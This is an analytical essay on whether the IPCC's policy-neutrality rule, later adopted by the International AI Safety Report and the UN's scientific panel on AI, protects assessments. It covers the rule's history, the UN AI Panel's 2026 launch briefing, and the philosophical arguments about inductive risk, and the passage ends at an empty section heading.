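# "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive": does avoiding recommendations protect climate and AI risk assessments?

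## Where the rule came from and which AI reports adopted it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate change research for governments. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) founded it in 1988. The IPCC describes its reports as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive: they cover the causes and effects of climate change and the options for responding to it, but leave the choice among those options to governments. Two newer assessments of artificial intelligence have adopted the same rule: the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and an assessment by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the "UN AI Panel").

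Supporters of the rule say it keeps an assessment credible among people who disagree about policy. Critics doubt that an assessment can be neutral, or think neutrality sacrifices too much usefulness. The IPCC did not start out with the rule, since the UN General Assembly asked it for recommendations in 1988.

### How the IPCC writes a report

Scientific assessments don't involve collecting new data. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, borrows a definition from Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues in which assessors review what experts know about a particular problem, judge how good the evidence is, and offer findings relevant to solving it.

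The IPCC has three working groups, which now cover the physical science (Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (II), and ways of limiting climate change (III). Governments set the agenda in a plenary session. Governments and international organisations then nominate experts, and the working groups choose teams of unpaid authors from the nominees. Drafts go through two rounds of review, the first by outside experts and the second by both governments and experts. According to *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), some 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the first round for the 1995 Working Group II report, with twenty to sixty reviewers for each chapter.

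Authors have considerable discretion over how they handle reviewers' comments, and this has gone wrong at least once. A Working Group III chapter for the same 1995 assessment valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Agrawala thinks the authors may have dismissed critical reviewers. In July 1995 the plenary declined to approve the report, a first for the IPCC.

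At the end, governments endorse the text in two ways. They "accept" the long chapters as a whole, which under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2018) means that delegates have not gone through them line by line. Delegates and authors do go through the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials read, one line at a time until they agree. After that, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024), authors may change the accepted chapters only to correct small errors or to match the summary, so negotiations over the summary can also lead to changes in the chapters.

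Delegates at these sessions rarely dispute whether a finding is true. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the IPCC from 1988 to 1997, says this of the 1995 summaries in *Key issues during the first decade of IPCC Activities* (Bolin, 2020), an essay he wrote in about 2004. He says the difficulty was choosing which conclusions to carry over from some 2,500 pages and how to word them. Agrawala gives the example of emissions. Developing countries want the summary to stress that industrialised countries produced most past emissions, while industrialised countries want it to stress that developing countries will produce most future ones. The summary could include both statements, but which one comes first, or gets dropped for space, is a political matter, and delegates treat it as one. A British diplomat remembered the 1990 plenary ending at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates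 crowded onto the podium and shouting at each other.

### From recommendations to neutrality

Before the IPCC existed, the main international statements on climate came from scientists who spoke only for themselves. A group of them met in Villach, Austria, in 1985. They forecast a rise in global temperature greater than any in human history and urged policymakers to start exploring responses with them. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, saw this as grounds for a treaty.

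American agencies could not agree on how to answer him. On Agrawala's account, the Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures, while the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments involved in the science first. An *intergovernmental* assessment offered each camp something, because it gave more time to those who wanted delay and made a treaty more likely in the long run. The United States proposed it, and the WMO and UNEP took it up.

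The General Assembly endorsed the new panel on 6 December 1988 in resolution 43/53, on a proposal from Malta. The wording in the UN General Assembly's *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988) is plain. It requests the heads of the WMO and UNEP to begin work, through the IPCC, on "a comprehensive review and recommendations" covering five subjects:

- the state of climate science;
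- research on social and economic impacts;
- possible strategies to delay, limit or mitigate climate change;
- existing international law that bears on the climate, and how to strengthen it;
- elements for a possible future climate convention.

Nothing in the resolution requires the panel to be neutral about policy.

The first assessment followed that request. Working Group III was then called the Response Strategies Working Group and was chaired by Frederick Bernthal, a US State Department official. The IPCC's 1990 *Policymakers Summary* gives the group's task as formulating "appropriate response strategies to global climate change". The full volume, *Climate Change*, lists possible elements for a framework convention. The chapter on energy and industry has a section headed "Recommendations", with separate parts for short-term and long-term strategy. Lawyers and negotiators dominated the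 group. The IPCC's Bureau, its small steering body, asked the other two working groups for peer review but not this one, because it did not think the standards of a scientific journal could sensibly apply.

Opinions differ on how well this worked. Bolin thought that Working Group III suffered from handling technical information and political judgement together, and he took the experience as a reason to separate them. *Origin and Design* is more positive. It suggests that, because no other forum for arguing about climate policy existed yet, the group may have drawn that argument away from the scientists in Working Groups I and II. But the same chapter also reports that the United States used its chairmanship to advertise its domestic efforts and play down the urgency of doing more.

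Many developing countries feared something close to that. By Agrawala's count, only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, attended the first plenary in 1988, and 48 attended in 1990. The IPCC itself cautioned in its 1990 overview that the report reflected the views of experts, not governments, least of all governments that had been unable to join every working group. In 1989 the General Assembly had complained in resolution 44/207, reprinted in the International Court of Justice's collection *General Assembly resolutions on Protection of global climate*, that developing countries' participation "remains limited". The resolution also named the General Assembly as the right place for concerted political action on the global environment.

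Agrawala reports that many African governments supported the panel, but Brazil and Mexico were especially suspicious of it. Those two countries also held that climate policy was bound up with development and so was not a job for a technical body. Pearce and Mahony write in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that distrust of the IPCC as a possible vehicle of Western diplomacy was also widespread in India. They add that India was among the countries that wanted the IPCC to stop negotiating policy.

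On 21 December 1990, the UN General Assembly gave the drafting of a climate convention to a new Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, open to every UN member state. The library record for *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1990) summarises the decision, resolution 45/212, and a later resolution with the same title (1991) gives the date. The committee first met in February 1991, and governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992. The IPCC went back to assessing research but stayed close to the talks. Bolin addressed every session of the committee, and the committee's first chairman, the French diplomat Jean Ripert, said that Working Group III's list of treaty elements had saved the negotiators from starting with nothing.

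So the separation first of all settled who would negotiate. The countries that pressed for it wanted the treaty written in a forum where they were properly represented, which meant confining the panel to assessment. Fear of politicisation also played some part from the beginning. Bolin recalls scientists asking in the early days whether delegates picked by foreign ministries would distort the assessment. But that worry was about governments inside the process. Organised attacks from outside came later, between 1990 and 1992, from two lobbying groups of the American fossil-fuel industry, the Global Climate Coalition and the Climate Council. Bolin writes that the strict separation proved "very valuable" in the heated arguments after the 1992 treaty, but a benefit that appeared later is weak evidence that anyone designed the rule for that purpose.

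The formal wording is in the Principles Governing IPCC Work, which the panel approved in Vienna on 1 October 1998. Paragraph 2 states that "IPCC reports should be neutral with respect to policy", with the qualification that they may need to deal objectively with scientific, technical and socio-economic factors that matter for applying particular policies. The IPCC (2003) reprinted the Principles for a review, and the reviewers found them sound and proposed three small corrections, none to the neutrality sentence. That sentence is still in the Chinese text that the IPCC (2018) posted, which includes amendments up to 2013. The IPCC website of 2008 stated the qualification a little more firmly, with "need to" in place of "may need to".

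The slogan is harder to date. Robert Watson, who chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002, used it in the same anniversary brochure as Bolin's essay, counting being "policy-relevant, but not policy-prescriptive" among the reasons for the panel's success. The phrase was therefore in use by about 2004, and probably earlier, since Watson did not present it as new. In 2013 the IPCC was more emphatic, describing its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive" in a statement quoted at the start of the chapter *Policy relevance and neutrality*.

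### What the rule permits

That statement contains three terms that people often conflate. A finding is *policy-relevant* if it bears on a decision that policymakers face, whether or not it favours one of the options. An assessment is *policy-neutral* if it does not favour one policy over another, though people disagree about what this requires in practice. A statement is *policy-prescriptive* if it says what governments or others should do.

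The 1998 Principles require neutrality, which is a stricter standard than the short form of the slogan, which only rules out prescription. For example, a report that works out the costs of a carbon tax in detail but gives each alternative a single paragraph is not prescriptive, because it doesn't tell anyone what to do, but it is hardly neutral.

It also helps to look at single sentences, since delegates argue about sentences. Four kinds matter here.

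| Kind of sentence | What it does | Climate example |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Says what is, was or will probably be the case | Human activities caused most of the warming of the last 50 years. |
| Conditional | Says what reaching a goal would require, without adopting the goal | To stay below the agreed warming limit, the world would need technologies that take carbon dioxide out of the air. |
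| Evaluative | Judges an outcome to be good, bad, tolerable or dangerous | Warming of more than 0.1 °C per decade is dangerous. |
| Prescriptive | Says what somebody should do | Governments should cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1988 levels by 2005. |

The descriptive example paraphrases a finding from the IPCC's 2001 report. The finding recommends nothing, yet Watson called it the report's most important and most policy-relevant conclusion.

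Assessments usually come close to giving advice by using conditional sentences. The example simplifies a result that Pearce and Mahony discuss: scenarios in which the world stayed below the agreed threshold depended on "negative emissions" technologies that barely existed when they wrote. A government that rejects the threshold can still accept the sentence, but only if it accepts the assumptions behind the word "need". Those assumptions may favour some policies over others even when the goal is left open.

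The rule is hardest to apply to evaluative sentences. The figure in the table comes from a 1987 workshop at Bellagio, Italy, whose participants proposed 0.1 °C per decade as a maximum rate of warming. Agrawala objects that calling one rate "tolerable" and a faster one "dangerous" is a value judgement, which scientists have no special qualification to make. Bolin says much the same about the climate convention's phrase "dangerous anthropogenic interference". Because the convention's purpose is to prevent such interference, an IPCC statement that a given level of warming is dangerous would tell the parties what to avoid, even without using the word "should". Such a statement arguably does not break the rule as the slogan words it, but it probably does break the 1998 version.

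The prescriptive example is also real. A conference on the atmosphere in Toronto made that call in June 1988, a few months before the IPCC's first session, and the IPCC no longer writes sentences like it.

### The AI assessments

Governments attending the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to commission the International AI Safety Report. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Independent experts write the report under Bengio's direction. They set out the evidence on risks and on ways of managing them, but make no policy recommendations. A panel of advisers nominated by governments and international organisations comments on the drafts, but the writers decide the final content, and there is no plenary or line-by-line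 approval.

The UN AI Panel is newer and has a firmer legal basis. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. It must report to the UN every year and may add shorter briefs on topics it chooses. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. The Secretary-General proposed the members, giving some weight to nominations from member states, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may have the same nationality. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. On 3 March they elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Bengio therefore has a leading role in both AI assessments.

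The FAQ says the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The panel's analysis is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its summary reports should inform policy choices rather than dictate them. The FAQ does not use "neutral", the stricter word from 1998, but the omission may mean little because the FAQ is a public explainer and not the resolution. Read literally, the FAQ asks the UN's AI experts not to tell governments what to do, but it does not ask them to avoid every judgement that might favour one policy.

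The UN's AI process began with the division of labour that the IPCC reached after two years of friction. Resolution 79/325 also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states discuss policy. The UN scheduled the dialogue's first full session for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the panel's first report on the programme. A separate advisory body, which the Secretary-General convened in 2023, had already been given the job of recommending policy to him. It proposed both the panel and the dialogue, and finished its work in 2024.

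Unlike in the IPCC, governments do not approve the text of either AI assessment. According to the FAQ, the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Member states had a say in who sits on the panel, but the members decide what to write. In the IPCC, a delegation that thinks a line of the summary favours a policy can hold up the whole document until the authors reword or remove the line. The AI experts have adopted the IPCC's rule without the procedure that enforces it, so they have to check their own text for recommendations.

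Agrawala describes line-by-line approval as a way to "buy global credibility amongst governments", but he also lists its drawbacks: hedged language, conclusions weakened until everyone can accept them, and one or two governments able to block the rest. He suggested letting a large majority approve the summaries instead. The Principles of 1998 kept consensus as the aim and gave dissenting governments only the right to have their views explained and, if they ask, recorded. Approval is also slow. In 1994 the chairman of the climate negotiations complained publicly that the IPCC could not deliver even a workshop in time for his meetings. An AI panel that must report every year could hardly work that way. Without government approval, its members can quickly publish a finding that some government dislikes, but no government has agreed to the wording and any of them can disown it.

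## The view that neutrality protects an assessment

The UN AI Panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, in a preliminary report that by design makes no recommendations. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, introduced it to journalists, and the co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, took questions. Several journalists asked what the panel had left out, so the co-chairs spent much of the briefing defending the rule against making recommendations. The United Nations transcript was generated by speech-recognition software and is not an official record, so the co-chairs' exact words may have differed slightly.

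### The co-chairs' defence

Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera English asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before their release. He said the US government had taken away Mythos and Fable 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic, and reinstated them only the night before.

Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role. Ressa admitted that this "may sound like a cop-out", but said that a report that doesn't prescribe is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". She said the prescribing would happen a week later, at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Bengio added that if the panel made recommendations, "our work would become very politicized", which would "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence.

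A journalist from the news agency AFP pressed them, saying that thirty years ago the IPCC was also mostly describing and explaining the science, and "it didn't work". Bengio answered by distinguishing truth from preferences, meaning people's values and wishes. "When they mix, the truth gets distorted," he said. He didn't explain how, but readers who dislike a recommendation have a motive to doubt the findings behind it, and authors who favour one have a motive to pick findings that support it.

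Bengio's example was delegates' political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, which happens even though the IPCC makes no recommendations. The example is a good reason to keep governments away from the text, as the UN AI Panel does, but it is weak evidence on whether experts should recommend anything.

The group may also have left out recommendations because it had little time. Ressa said that the 40 members, who came from 37 countries and had mostly never worked together, wrote the report in about a month and a half. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most negotiation. At that speed, the members would probably have struggled to agree on policies as well.

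The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) makes a similar case in its preliminary report. It describes its mandate as scientific, not political, and says that this should make its findings comparable across regions and "resilient to political cycles". Presumably, a new government that rejects its predecessor's AI policy could still use a report that never endorsed that policy. The panel's report is only a few months old, so this has not yet been tested.

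### The IPCC's version

The IPCC's leaders have long credited neutrality with part of the panel's success, as Watson and Bolin did in the anniversary brochure. In *Climatic clarity* (2005), published in the British magazine Prospect, a scientist who had worked on the assessments made a more specific case for neutrality. Two British politicians, Dick Taverne and Nigel Lawson, had attacked the IPCC in earlier issues. Lawson wrote that in "the IPCC story" the only solution was to cut carbon dioxide emissions as much and as soon as possible, preferably through the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets.

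The scientist replied that this was simply wrong. Governments had negotiated Kyoto under the climate convention, while the IPCC had recommended nothing and continually reminded its authors not to make recommendations. The scientist also mentioned a benefit that the AI co-chairs did not raise, which is that the IPCC could continue to attract the best scientists "only by maintaining and flaunting its neutrality". This matters because the authors are unpaid. Flaunting neutrality is important too, because neutrality can protect an assessment only if people know about it.

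Two political scientists, Haas and Stevens, made the general claim in 2011 that "the more autonomous and independent science is from policy, the greater its potential influence", a sentence that reappears in *Origin and Design*. This supports the rule against recommendations if independence means that scientists do not tell governments what to do, but independence can also mean that governments do not control what scientists write. The Villach scientists spoke only for themselves and gave advice. IPCC authors give no advice, but governments must approve their summaries.

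Haas and Stevens seem to care most about control. They think governments designed the IPCC to keep its scientists under close control, so they can hardly regard it as a model of independence. Their claim therefore supports the UN AI Panel's freedom from government approval more directly than it supports a ban on recommendations. Haas (2018) adds in *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics* that scientists have authority because of the benefits people believe they provide. If so, an assessment could also lose authority by being too cautious to be useful.

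### Three kinds of protection

Defenders of the rule often don't distinguish between three ways it might protect an assessment, though each could work without the others. It could keep rival governments in one process, deprive critics of an argument, or leave recommendations to somebody else.

Ressa's remark about Washington and Beijing concerns rival governments, which can accept the same description of a problem even when they want different policies. For example, the panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that they define those thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. A government that wants an international testing body can use this finding, and so can one that would rather leave testing to its own agencies. If the panel had recommended the international body, the second government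 would have had a reason to dismiss the finding along with the advice, or to stop cooperating with the panel.

Some early signs suggest that the report is usable in China. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported the findings without objection. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted the report's "non-politicized" positioning and praised the agreement among experts from different countries. But Xinhua drew heavily on the panel's press release, and neither text shows that the Chinese government would have objected to recommendations.

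Representation could also explain the friendly reception. The panel has two Chinese and two American members, as well as members from Russia, Iran and many developing countries. In the 1980s Bolin told the climate scientist Stephen Schneider that many countries did not trust assessments if their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he asked, according to *Origin and Design*. On that view, governments stay because their own people take part, whether or not the report contains recommendations.

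Neutrality protects an assessment from critics in a different way. If an opponent accuses the assessment of pushing a policy, its defenders can point out that it recommends none. The reply to Lawson made this point, as did Britain's energy ministry when it defended a later IPCC report. Alex Henney, a critic, quotes the ministry in his *Supplementary written evidence* to Parliament as seeing no evidence that the IPCC had sought "to propose a policy response". The United Nations FAQ already offers the same defence for the UN AI Panel, repeating the promise not to prescribe policy when it answers whether the panel wants to slow down AI innovation or regulate it.

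Bengio relied on the protection of leaving recommendations to others when he told a Canadian journalist that "there are others who do" make them. Guterres had just made one. In the official text of his remarks, the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he tells governments "Do not wait" and adds that the panel "does not work alone". He then left the room, "in full respect for the Panel's independence", before the co-chairs spoke. Because the call to act came from a politician, anyone who disliked it could argue with him without disputing the panel's evidence.

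The co-chairs separate their own roles in a similar way. Bengio said that he, Ressa and many of their colleagues take part in policy debates outside the panel because scientists' voices matter. Ressa said that if governments failed to act, the matter would have to go to the people, but added that she was not speaking as a panel chair.

This arrangement depends on the audience knowing who is speaking and in what role, and the UN does not always make that clear. In its press release for the launch (United Nations, 2026), Guterres urges leaders to act "without delay". A few lines earlier, Ressa, named as co-chair, calls the risks "too high", an evaluative statement made in her official role. The UN's regional information centre, UNRIC, described the panel as "scientific rather than regulatory" in *AI explained*, which is subtitled "Why the world needs to act now".

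Someone else also has to make the recommendations that an assessment leaves out. Ressa said that the prescribing would happen in Geneva, but the United Nations describes the Global Dialogue there as a place to share practices and build common understanding, not a regulatory or enforcement body. The Dialogue might end without any agreed advice.

### The argument and what would count against it

The case for the rule can be set out as four premises:

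1. A report can avoid prescribing.
2. Readers notice that it does.
3. Opponents attack assessments because they prescribe, or find it harder to attack those that do not.
4. What the assessment loses in usefulness is worth the protection.

Premise 3 is about critics, so an argument that the rule keeps governments' support would have to replace it with the premise that governments would abandon or ignore an assessment if they disliked its recommendations. The division of labour mainly supports premise 4, since an assessment loses less by omitting recommendations if somebody else makes them.

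The best evidence that a report can't avoid prescribing would be recommendations in one whose authors tried to leave them out. Some passages come close to recommending something. In its section on concentration, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that current systems exclude much of the world's population, then states, "Proactive investment is needed." This doesn't name who should invest, but it is close to advice.

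The co-chairs went further in conversation. Ressa described the report's "strongest directional claim" as an urgent shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. The report's own sentence on the subject, quoted in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026), is more careful and identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. Ressa turned this finding about causes into a policy of regulating the "machinery" rather than policing individual pieces of content. When a Reuters journalist later suggested that poorer countries would need some kind of broader initiative, since none of them could deal with the AI gap alone, Bengio replied, "I didn't say it, but yeah."

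Slips like these show that the rule is hard to keep, especially in front of journalists, but not that it is impossible, since an editor could have rewritten the sentence about investment as a conditional. Salvaggio makes the deeper objection that even the panel's definition of AI is political. If he is right, careful editing will not be enough.

The rule cannot protect the panel much if readers come away believing that it recommended something. The coverage in July was mixed. *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters summary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, listed findings and attributed no recommendations to the panel. But Engadget introduced *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace* (Moon, 2026) with a line saying that, according to the panel, better safeguards "are needed". McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns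 of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, quoted the panel's claim to a "non-political mandate" and still read the report as advocating the rapid spread of AI. His disbelief is worse for the panel than if he had missed the claim.

A handful of articles can't show how most readers see the report. A survey of what officials and members of the public think the panel recommended could provide better evidence.

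The *Prospect* dispute gives only limited support to the premise that opponents attack recommendations. Lawson blamed the IPCC for a policy it had never recommended. The IPCC's rule against recommending policies did not prevent that attack, though it did make a short, accurate reply possible. *Political climate* (2005), an earlier *Prospect* essay, described a single argument that ran from the IPCC's findings to Kyoto and then to a 60% cut in emissions by 2050, and attributed it to most of the media and some senior scientists. Critics can connect the IPCC's findings to a policy even if the IPCC does not recommend one.

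Most of the other charges had nothing to do with recommendations. Taverne, Lawson and a House of Lords committee accused the IPCC of suppressing dissent. Taverne also complained that the IPCC ignored the benefits of warming, such as milder winters in northern Europe, and cited two critics of the exchange rates it used to project economic growth. *Climatic clarity* had to answer these charges with details of what the IPCC had done. For example, the IPCC had set aside several days of meetings for the exchange-rate critics and paid their airfares, and its reports discussed the benefits of warming at length. Neutrality about Kyoto was never likely to satisfy Lawson, who wanted to close the IPCC down and give its work to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

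A comparison would count against the premise if it showed that neutral assessments drew as many attacks as similar ones that made recommendations, and lost as much trust or influence as a result. Counting attacks on the IPCC alone isn't enough, because nobody knows how many it would have faced if it had recommended policies.

If governments do nothing with findings that come without advice, as the AFP journalist objected, the IPCC and the AI panels may be protecting assessments that have little effect. *'Neutral' experts* (Rietig, 2014) examines when government representatives found expert input useful in the UN climate negotiations between 2009 and 2011. Deep knowledge and long involvement mattered, but so did strategies such as approaching representatives proactively. This offers some support for experts doing more than publishing a report and waiting for a call. It is weaker evidence for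 making recommendations, because an expert can seek out a delegate and still only explain the findings, as Bolin did when he addressed the treaty negotiators.

Avoiding recommendations may also have a greater downside for AI than for climate, because of what the panel calls the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers need evidence to decide well, but by the time it is conclusive it may be too late to act. Ressa told the AFP journalist that policy fails when it waits for evidence and also when it acts without it. Scientists who say only what the evidence supports leave governments to decide how much evidence is enough, and many governments would like help with that decision. They can also wait a long time for new evidence on a problem that Elizondo, in his question, said was changing "hour by hour". The panel may publish briefs in the meantime, but its next annual report is due to inform the second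 Global Dialogue, in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

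## The view that the claim to neutrality is false or misleading

In 2017, the philosophers of science Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown concluded that the IPCC's claim that its work is policy-neutral is "extremely misleading". They also thought that misunderstandings of the claim had damaged the IPCC's work and image. To help the IPCC recover its credibility, they looked for a meaning of "neutral" that its work could satisfy.

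### What "neutral" could mean

Someone who hears that the IPCC is neutral could take this in at least four ways:

- Politics plays no part in how the IPCC writes its reports.
- The authors' moral and political values do not affect their findings.
- The IPCC takes no position on whether governments should respond to climate change at all.
- The IPCC does not favour one response over another.

The first is plainly false, since governments nominate authors, review drafts and approve the summaries. In a companion paper, *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, Brown and Havstad add that the neutrality statement itself came out of a political negotiation and was meant to limit the IPCC's influence on climate talks. Their source is one unnamed person who knew about the negotiation. This is thin evidence, although their account fits what developing countries wanted in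 1990. They also overstate governments' control when they write that delegates negotiate the full reports line by line. Delegates do this only for the summaries.

Brown and Havstad explain the harm with a general point about democracy. The police have to answer to the public because they have power over other people, but a private club, which has no power over outsiders, can run itself as it likes. Brown and Havstad think that the public sees the IPCC as having authority over policy while being free from outside control, and that it has this authority because people believe it is free. In their view, this lets governments shape a document in private and then publish it with the authority of science, and it also distorts criticism. Opponents accuse the IPCC of bias or "junk science" but rarely of failing to act in the public interest, because a purely scientific body would not have to answer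 for that.

This is a plausible account of how a misleading label could do damage, but whether the label misleads depends on what readers believe. The two philosophers acknowledge that the IPCC publishes its procedures, and their main example of the misunderstanding is a 2013 *New York Times* article that called the IPCC a body of several hundred scientists. Showing that the label did harm would require finding out whether people who thought the IPCC was free of politics trusted it less once they learned how it works.

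Havstad and Brown defend a more modest meaning, roughly that the IPCC does not tell governments what to do, but does tell them that something needs to be done and describes a range of options. The IPCC would then be neutral in the fourth sense but not in the third. This fits the reports better than the official wording does, but it is a large concession, because doing nothing is also a policy, and someone who favours it is unlikely to call the IPCC neutral "with respect to policy", as the 1998 Principles require. Havstad and Brown advise future assessments to choose their words carefully. The UN AI Panel's FAQ avoids the word "neutral".

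### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers have argued most about the second meaning, that values do not affect the findings. They call the aim behind it the *value-free ideal*. As Brown defines it in *For Values in Science*, moral and political values may influence which questions scientists study and how they treat the people they study, but not what they conclude from the evidence. Only "epistemic" values, such as accuracy, may influence those conclusions.

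The main objection to the ideal is the *argument from inductive risk*, which the American philosopher Richard Rudner put forward in 1953. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one always risks being wrong. Somebody therefore has to decide how strong the evidence must be, and Rudner held that this depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Suppose that a group of assessors must either state that a chemical is dangerous or say nothing. If they raise a false alarm, governments ban a harmless product, at a cost of 1. If they miss a real danger, people fall ill, at a cost of 4. Being right costs nothing. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the chemical is dangerous. The expected cost of stating the danger is then (1 − *p*) × 1, and the expected cost of silence is *p* × 4. Stating it is cheaper when

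1 − *p* < 4*p*, which means *p* > 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

If the values are reversed, so that a false alarm does 4 units of harm and a missed danger does 1, stating the danger does less expected harm only when *p* is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If the evidence puts the probability at 50%, assessors who use the first set of values should announce a danger and those who use the second should not, even though they agree about all the evidence.

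Any threshold for reporting a danger implies a judgment about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger. Even a 50% threshold is not neutral, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Assessors who wait until they are 95% sure act as if a false alarm were nineteen times worse than a missed danger. They may be following the custom of their field without having considered this comparison, but the custom still protects some people at the expense of others.

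The consequences of error only set the threshold and do not change *p*. A manufacturer's wish that the chemical were harmless is not evidence that it is, and the argument does not justify scientists in believing what they like.

Heather Douglas revived and strengthened the argument in 2000. She based it on the ordinary moral responsibility to consider the foreseeable consequences of one's mistakes, from which scientists are not exempt. She also pointed out that it applies to other decisions in research besides the choice of a threshold. One of her main examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Scientists had to interpret ambiguous data long before anyone drew a conclusion, and each interpretation could err towards too much regulation or too little.

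Brown sets out the argument as a series of premises and thinks only one is open to serious attack, namely that if scientists ought to weigh consequences such as illness or lost income, then moral and political values have a proper role in scientific reasoning. Brown accepts that the argument applies only where scientists can foresee consequences outside science, so it may not affect some research. It clearly applies to climate assessments.

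### Reporting probabilities instead

In the example, the assessors could report only that the probability is 50%. A government that fears illness more than lost trade would act on that figure, a government with the opposite priorities would wait, and the assessors would not have to choose between those priorities. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued against Rudner in 1956 that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them.

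Gregor Betz developed the reply in 2013 with the IPCC as his model. Scientists often can't give a single probability, but they can report a range, show what several models predict, or say that an outcome is possible but that they can't tell how likely it is. If even this is too uncertain, they can say that they don't know. Betz thinks scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as secure as facts policymakers already take for granted, such as the toxicity of plutonium. He wants scientists to keep their own values out of their findings for democratic reasons. Political decisions depend on those findings, so he argues that experts who build their values into them let a few people set goals that elected institutions should set.

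The IPCC's guidance to its authors works much as Betz recommends. It distinguishes six levels of understanding. Authors should simply say so where understanding is poor, and give a full probability distribution only at the highest level. Betz claims only that the guidance shows how scientists could avoid the value judgements that Rudner and Douglas thought unavoidable, not that the IPCC always follows it well.

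Rudner anticipated part of this. A statement that the probability is 50% can also be wrong, and somebody must decide whether the evidence for that figure is good enough. Betz would answer that the assessors should give a range. But if they report 30% to 60%, the government that acts above 20% will act and the one that acts above 80% will wait. If they report 10% to 90% to be safe, neither government can tell what to do. The wider range is less likely to be wrong but also less useful, and the assessors need some view of the consequences to decide whether avoiding error or being useful matters more.

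Other critics focus on the choices scientists make before they state a probability. Brown reports an argument, which he and Havstad share with Douglas and Eric Winsberg, that scientists make too many uncertain choices about data, models and assumptions to pass them all on to policymakers, though they might defer a few of the important ones. This seems right about a large climate model, but it does not show that the remaining choices all favour the same policy, or that any of them has much effect on the result.

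Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, objects on moral grounds, appealing to a "no-passing-the-buck" principle that requires scientists to offer their judgement when policymakers need it. A scientist who will commit only to a heavily hedged statement, and won't say whether the plain one is true, may be breaking this principle. The IPCC's 2007 report may show how caution can fail policymakers. It left out some extreme and very uncertain projections of sea-level rise. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that this did policymakers a disservice, because people who plan coastal defences would want to know about an unlikely disaster. But Betz could use the same example, because the IPCC could have included the projections by hedging more and saying how uncertain they were.

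In a 2015 reply to Betz, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John doubted that hedging lets the IPCC avoid value judgements. Its hedged statements depend on a body of evidence that somebody has to choose. The IPCC makes little use of "grey literature", reports published outside academic journals by governments, companies and charities. Excluding it keeps out some errors but may also keep out true information about local damage, so the choice has its own inductive risk. John also thought that a report with every uncertainty spelled out would be too complicated for policymakers to use. They would need interpreters, who would have to decide what to state without hedging.

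In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, a study of the debate over neonicotinoid insecticides, John argues that inductive risk bears on what scientists owe to the people they are addressing, and that the argument does not apply to public communication. He thinks there are ethical and political reasons for keeping ethical and political values out of what scientists tell the public. The chemical example suggests one. An adviser with a single client can set the threshold according to how much each kind of error would harm that client. Readers of a public report differ in which error would harm them more, so a threshold that suits some of them will mislead the others. They might all do better with a fixed standard that they know about and can allow for.

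Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Brown describes a near consensus among specialists against the value-free ideal, while Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that they overrate the argument and have never refuted Jeffrey's objection. For assessments, Betz seems to be right about most of the problem. Readers who are told "50%" can apply their own threshold, which they couldn't do if told only "dangerous". But hedging doesn't remove the value judgments involved in choosing sources, models and the width of ranges, so the claim that values never affect the findings is false.

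### What climate scientists think they are doing

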